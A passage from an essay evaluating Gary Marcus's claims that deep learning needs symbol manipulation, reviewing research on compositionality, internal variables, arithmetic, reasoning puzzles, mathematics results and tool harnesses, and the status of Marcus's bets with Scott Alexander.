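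Marcus was right to treat this as evidence that architecture matters. But the stack and tape were differentiable, so the networks learned to use them by ordinary gradient training. That also weakens Browning and LeCun's claim that symbolic parts are incompatible with deep learning. The transformers had to produce the whole answer without writing any intermediate steps. A reasoning model can write such steps and reread them, which gives it a kind of external memory that those transformers lacked.

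Training can also improve compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they combine. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed this in Nature in 2023 using a method called meta-learning. They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented language. In one task "dax" might stand for a red circle and another word for "three times", and in the next task the meanings changed. The network therefore couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to work out each word's contribution from a few examples, then recombine the words. On new languages of the same kind, it did about as well as people and made similar mistakes. It still failed on kinds of generalisation it had not practised, such as producing longer outputs.

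Lake later joined four other researchers in a broader argument. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reviewed three abilities that cognitive scientists had used as evidence for symbols in the mind:

- On compositionality, they note that language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They also acknowledge that changes in capitalisation or spelling can still alter a model's behaviour.
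- Productivity is the ability to produce and process new structures. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and language models generally keep to the rules of syntax when they write something new.
- The evidence is weaker on inductive biases. People learn language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million words and language models from trillions. With human-sized data the models are much less impressive, although meta-learning can give a network biases that let it learn some rules from a few examples.

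Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are no longer good evidence that human minds work with symbols. This bears directly on the argument Marcus inherited from Fodor and Pylyshyn, but less on his engineering argument, because human-like mistakes that support a network as a theory of the mind would still be faults in a calculator. Griffiths and colleagues also accept that training on perfectly systematic data does not by itself make a new network systematic, and that most of the successful networks learned from text and code produced by people who use symbols. A network may need such material to learn symbolic skills, though the same could be true of people.

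### Variables inside a language model

Correct answers don't show how a network reached them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for variables inside Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They used the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants, giving the model a few examples made of arbitrary tokens and asking it to complete a new one.

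The researchers traced the answer through three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Heads in the early layers represented each token mostly by its role in the pattern, A or B, regardless of which token it was. Heads in the middle layers predicted the next role, and later heads retrieved the token that filled it. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from one prompt into another, the answer changed as it would if the roles had changed, so the activity helped cause the answer.

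This is close to a variable in Marcus's sense, and the model acquired it through training. The result does not show that the model uses such variables for algebra or logic, or that it applies them without error. The roles are also patterns of continuous activity, which gives some support to LeCun's hope that vectors could take the place of symbols. The architecture also helps. Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to memory look-up in symbolic computing, because information at one position can direct the network to another. Marcus had written that if symbol manipulation isn't innate, then something else that makes it learnable must be, and attention may be part of this.

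Arithmetic shows another way vectors can follow a rule. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe earlier work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that repeats as it rises. A simpler version uses a clock face. If each unit turns the hand by 36 degrees, ten units make a full circle. Turning the hand 7 units and then 5 more leaves it at 72 degrees, which stands for 2, the last digit of 12. Rotation therefore performs the addition without an explicit rule for carrying. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no comparably simple form in this kind of representation, which may help explain why language models add so much better than they multiply.

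Bolton and colleagues found signs of such a representation in the mistakes of small models that answered without showing their working. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. The model seemed to track parity better than the digit itself. There is no reason to expect a symbolic program to make errors of this kind. Similar-sized models from Meta and Google didn't show the pattern, so models may not all do arithmetic the same way.

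### Long puzzles and easy questions

The best-known counter-evidence is Apple's June 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. They did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm, which is the result that most strongly supports Marcus's argument.

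Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of these failures came from the design of the tests. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes at least 32,767 moves, too many to list within the models' output limits. The Apple team had also marked models wrong for not solving some versions of a river-crossing puzzle that had no solution. Lawsen found that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disc puzzle.

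A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), supported both sides. The models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable ones. But they still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves, even when they could work in stages. A system with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete that puzzle 77% of the time. The models of 2025 could therefore state the rule as a program but could not reliably carry it out move by move, which is a real limitation but not the same as having no rule.

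*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also tests reliability, but with much easier questions. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average was 85.8%. Compounding would produce most of that drop, since four independent answers, each with a 96% to 98% chance of being right, would all be right 85% to 92% of the time. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so everyday error rates should be lower.

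Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Marcus's argument gave no reason to expect this, because he considered perception the strength of deep learning and rules its weakness. Models can also fail when they perceive the input correctly. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), models read numbers from pictures and sound recordings with over 99% accuracy but still got the multiplication wrong. Printed digits are easy to recognise, but multiplying them exactly takes many steps.

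### Which of Marcus's classes fits?

The evidence now favours classifying deep learning as a system that can learn symbol manipulation, whereas Marcus classified it as one that cannot fully do so. Networks have learned to multiply, to recombine invented words and to use something like variables, and in most of these cases the network was an ordinary transformer trained differently. Marcus's classification still fits transformers that must answer in one pass when their inputs are much longer than those in training.

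Marcus could object that he asked for the "full machinery" of symbol manipulation, and that no language model applies a rule as reliably as a simple program does. But people don't either, and he counts them as symbol manipulators. If a learner can make occasional mistakes and still qualify, the best reasoning models qualify too.

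## Did deep learning on its own stall?

Marcus put no dates or probabilities in the Noema essay, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. He had been more specific two months earlier, in an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* compared GPT-2 (about 1 billion parameters) with GPT-3 (about 100 billion). GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better. It was still 1,000 times smaller than the human brain, by an estimate Alexander called irresponsible. He saw no reason to assume the improvement would stop short of human level, though he was close to 50-50 on the theory behind this.

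### Marcus's odds and bets

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that symbol manipulation has to be part of the solution. Alexander's figures were 60% and 34%. Marcus gave less than a 20% chance that scaling existing types of network could produce both reliable reasoning and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person.

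He then accepted two of Alexander's predictions as bets. Both concern the first system that most people agree is AGI:

- It will descend from the kind of deep learning that produced GPT-3, without a paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding the neurosymbolic systems Marcus favours. Alexander gave this 66%.
- It will involve no further paradigm shift at all, beyond the minimum a model needs to handle more than short pieces of text, such as sensors, actuators and longer inputs. Alexander gave this 40%.

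Neither man named a stake or a judge. Alexander restated both sets of odds in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228* and then ended the exchange. Both bets are still open because neither man thinks AGI has arrived. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defined AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and 50% by 2034.

The bets may be hard to settle even then. Marcus said he would count a change as a paradigm shift if it made language models only one component in a larger architecture, with a symbolic memory the system could read and write. His example was MRKL, a design from the company AI21 that connects a language model to outside tools such as a calculator. Many of today's AI agents fit that description, but Alexander could say that tools are just the actuators his wording allows.

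Marcus also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if "GPT-10" was "just like GPT-3", only bigger, and could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films. OpenAI has since changed its training methods, so no current model meets the first condition, however capable it is.

Two other bets have clearer terms. Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, but Musk did not reply. According to *Gary Marcus*, a collection of passages from Alexander's blog, Musk would have won if an AI could do three of five tasks, one of which was answering complicated questions about a novel. Marcus later bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not achieve feats such as a Nobel-calibre discovery and a Pulitzer-quality book by the end of 2027. Alexander thought the terms favoured Marcus, because Brundage could still lose if AI made the discovery but fell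 short on the book.

### From ChatGPT to reasoning models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Both were much more capable than GPT-3, but neither isolated the effect of scaling. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, and it did not disclose GPT-4's size.

Image generators improved too. In April 2022 Marcus had written that "Compositionality *is* the wall", because DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a red cube and a blue cube as described. Alexander bet one of his readers that by June 2025 an image model would get three of five intricate scenes right, with ten tries at each. One scene was a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. DALL-E 2 failed all five. Within three months Alexander claimed victory with Google's Imagen. Marcus objected that five examples were too few to show much. Alexander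 partly agreed, and later claimed a more decisive win in a post titled *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

Marcus was still predicting trouble in July 2024, when he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it would not disappear completely. That September, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Reports followed that making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns, and Marcus wrote in Fortune in 2025 that he had always known the scaling trend "couldn't last forever".

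Both sides can explain these events. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, Lovely (2026) lists three announcements that deep learning had hit a wall: Marcus's in 2022, the one in late 2024, and another after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. Lovely argues that each technique improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and that researchers sustain progress by moving to the next one. By this account, the returns from enlarging models were diminishing in 2024, but training models to reason took over. Marcus's warning was reasonable as a claim about enlarging models but wrong as a forecast for the field. In early 2025, Marcus conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, might work, but he thought the Nautilus essay was "bang on" in most other respects.

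Whether reasoning models support Marcus depends on whether they still count as deep learning. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes them as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. Marcus disagreed in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, a July 2025 post about models from OpenAI and Musk's xAI. He argued that reasoning models use symbolic techniques, such as searching through several solutions and combining the results, and that developers train them partly on data generated by symbolic rules.

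Some of this is right. A program that marks answers to mathematics problems is symbolic, and it helps train the network. But the finished network can work without it. As Seidenberg and Elman replied about their syllable network, training a network with an outside signal doesn't build a rule into it. If the network ends up reasoning well by itself, deep learning has produced that ability, with help from a symbolic program during training.

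### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a fairly direct comparison between systems with and without symbolic tools. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which Marcus counted as neurosymbolic, reached the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that mechanically checks each step. Symbolic machinery was useful at this level, but by 2025 it was no longer necessary. That year OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard, solving five of the six problems with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without a formal proof checker.

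Research mathematics followed in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists the main results. In May an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium problem, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. Proof checkers such as Lean are valuable for this work. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed on November 20 that researchers had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates but none that had them. This fits one of Marcus's 2022 arguments for hybrids, that symbols are suited to formal verification.

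That was the day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Suppose each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than √n. Up to one million, for example, there are 78,498 primes, about 130 fewer than the estimate, while √n is 1,000.

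The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further checks on all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

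Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misinterpreting it. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean, which he called a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that people had built over years. Few other fields have comparable tools. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

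He is right about the human contribution. Alpöge chose the problem and found the simpler setting from which the argument was developed. But Alpöge also credited Claude with a key step in the construction and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length.

Marcus's description of Lean is less accurate. Lean can fill in some routine steps, but it mainly checks arguments, and here a mathematician and a neural network supplied them. Lean's error messages must have helped with the formal version, but it is unclear how much they helped find the proof. The result is therefore good evidence for combining networks with symbolic checkers, but weak evidence that the network could not do the mathematical reasoning.

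The Deep Blue comparison doesn't fit well either. Deep Blue was a chess machine that relied on symbolic search, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use for writing and programming. Marcus has a better point about verification. In 2024 he predicted that methods relying on it would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. Williams also thinks AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus both think testing matters, so much of their disagreement is about how many valuable tasks can be tested reliably.

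Others besides Marcus underestimated progress in mathematics. According to Williams, expert forecasters had recently given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Do tools and harnesses vindicate Marcus?

Marcus's main defence of his record is that the best systems are no longer pure neural networks. In the July 2025 post he pointed out that OpenAI's o3 can write a program and run it in Python, a symbolic language. He found that o3 could build a crossword grid this way, while a version of ChatGPT that didn't seem to use code produced non-words such as "RCRCT". He was most impressed by a graph from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, which showed the model's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard set of questions. By xAI's figures,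 it got about 25% right without tools and about 39% with them.

The improvement is large, but code may not account for all of it. Grok's tools also included web search, and many of the questions test obscure knowledge, so some of the gain probably came from looking things up. Marcus cautioned that attaching a code interpreter to a language model might not lead to AGI. He wrote that o3 hallucinated more than o1 and that a network can still write faulty code for an unfamiliar problem.

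Marcus went further in April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he described a 3,167-line piece of code at its centre, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, as "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

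These figures show that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional code, but not how much that code contributes. A web browser also contains thousands of if-then rules, and nobody considers them intelligent. Marcus himself called the symbolic part "a mess". If surrounding a neural network with ordinary code makes a program neurosymbolic, then nearly every AI product has always been neurosymbolic, because neural networks need conventional software to run.

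Critics sometimes unfairly accuse Marcus of stretching the word "neurosymbolic" after the fact. He praised MRKL in June 2022, and the Nautilus essay already listed AlphaGo as a hybrid. The AI researcher François Chollet also says that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. When asked, Marcus said he does not see the laboratories' use of harnesses (the software that runs a model's tools, manages its memory and repeats its calls) as a failure.

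Showing that tool use counts against the other side is harder. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky and colleagues argued that people do long multiplication by writing the problem down, so that each step requires only simple pattern recognition on the marks. In their account the symbols are on the paper, and the brain is a network that has learned to use them. Browning and LeCun similarly view symbols as cultural inventions, and a model that learns to write Python fits that view well. Marcus objected that developers build in the capacity to run code. Developers do build the interpreter, but the model learns from training what code to write and, in large part, when to run it.

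Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, opposes hybrids for a different reason. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Scientific American reports that he thinks adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His argument applies to rules for how a system should think, but much less to a calculator or a proof checker.

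Tests that change only the model or only the harness show how much each contributes. The team behind SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, tests models in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python that only lets the model type commands into a terminal. GPT-4o fixed about 22% of the bugs in this harness, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fixed about 74%. The harness was equally simple for both, so the gain came from better models. But the harness can matter too. When the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor tested how well agents could reproduce published scientific results, Opus 4.5 scored 42% in one harness and 78% in Claude Code.

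The model and the harness both matter, so Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic leaves out the model's contribution. The timing also counts against his claim. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, but *November Inflection* (2026), on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, dates the turning point in AI programming to that November, when Opus 4.5 became available in Claude Code. However, even the minimal harness gives the model a terminal, so none of these results show what a network could do without symbolic tools.

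### Scaling alone and deep learning alone

In the Claude Code post, Marcus treated "not because of scaling" as though it meant "because of symbols". A third possibility is that researchers found better ways to train networks.

The scaling laws show why this matters. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that loss falls as a small power of the computation C used in training:

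loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Three successive tenfold increases would lower a loss of 100 to about 89, then 79, then 71, with each reduction a little smaller than the one before. If computation grows steadily and methods don't improve, progress on this measure should gradually slow.

Capabilities, which are distinct from loss, showed no such slowdown. In late 2025, Lovely found that the curve had stayed "steady and steep" on almost any measure. This fits Lovely's account of one technique taking over from another, though it doesn't prove that better methods were responsible. Reasoning models are the clearest example, because their developers changed how they trained the networks rather than only enlarging them.

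That account supports Marcus's claim that scaling alone is not enough, because more computation with the same method would probably have produced less progress. Browning and LeCun had also written that scaling would not be enough, so this was never their main dispute with Marcus. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus still argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need", which is easier to criticize than deep learning.

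The case for deep learning is that the best-known improvements, such as reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, still work by adjusting a network's weights. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes today's language models as "perceptrons all the way down", a reference to Rosenblatt's early neural networks. Marcus suspects that symbolic programs play a larger part in preparing training data than outsiders know, and he may be right, since laboratories disclose little about their methods. Even so, deep learning did not stall in the way he expected.

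This also affects his two bets with Alexander. If training models to reason counts as a paradigm shift, and AGI comes from that line of work, Marcus would win the bet that AGI will need a further paradigm shift. He would lose the bet about symbols unless tools and harnesses count as symbolic. Alexander has since argued, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that needing a new paradigm might not delay AGI by much. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but researchers spent most of that time scaling up, and a laboratory with a new idea today would already have the computing power.
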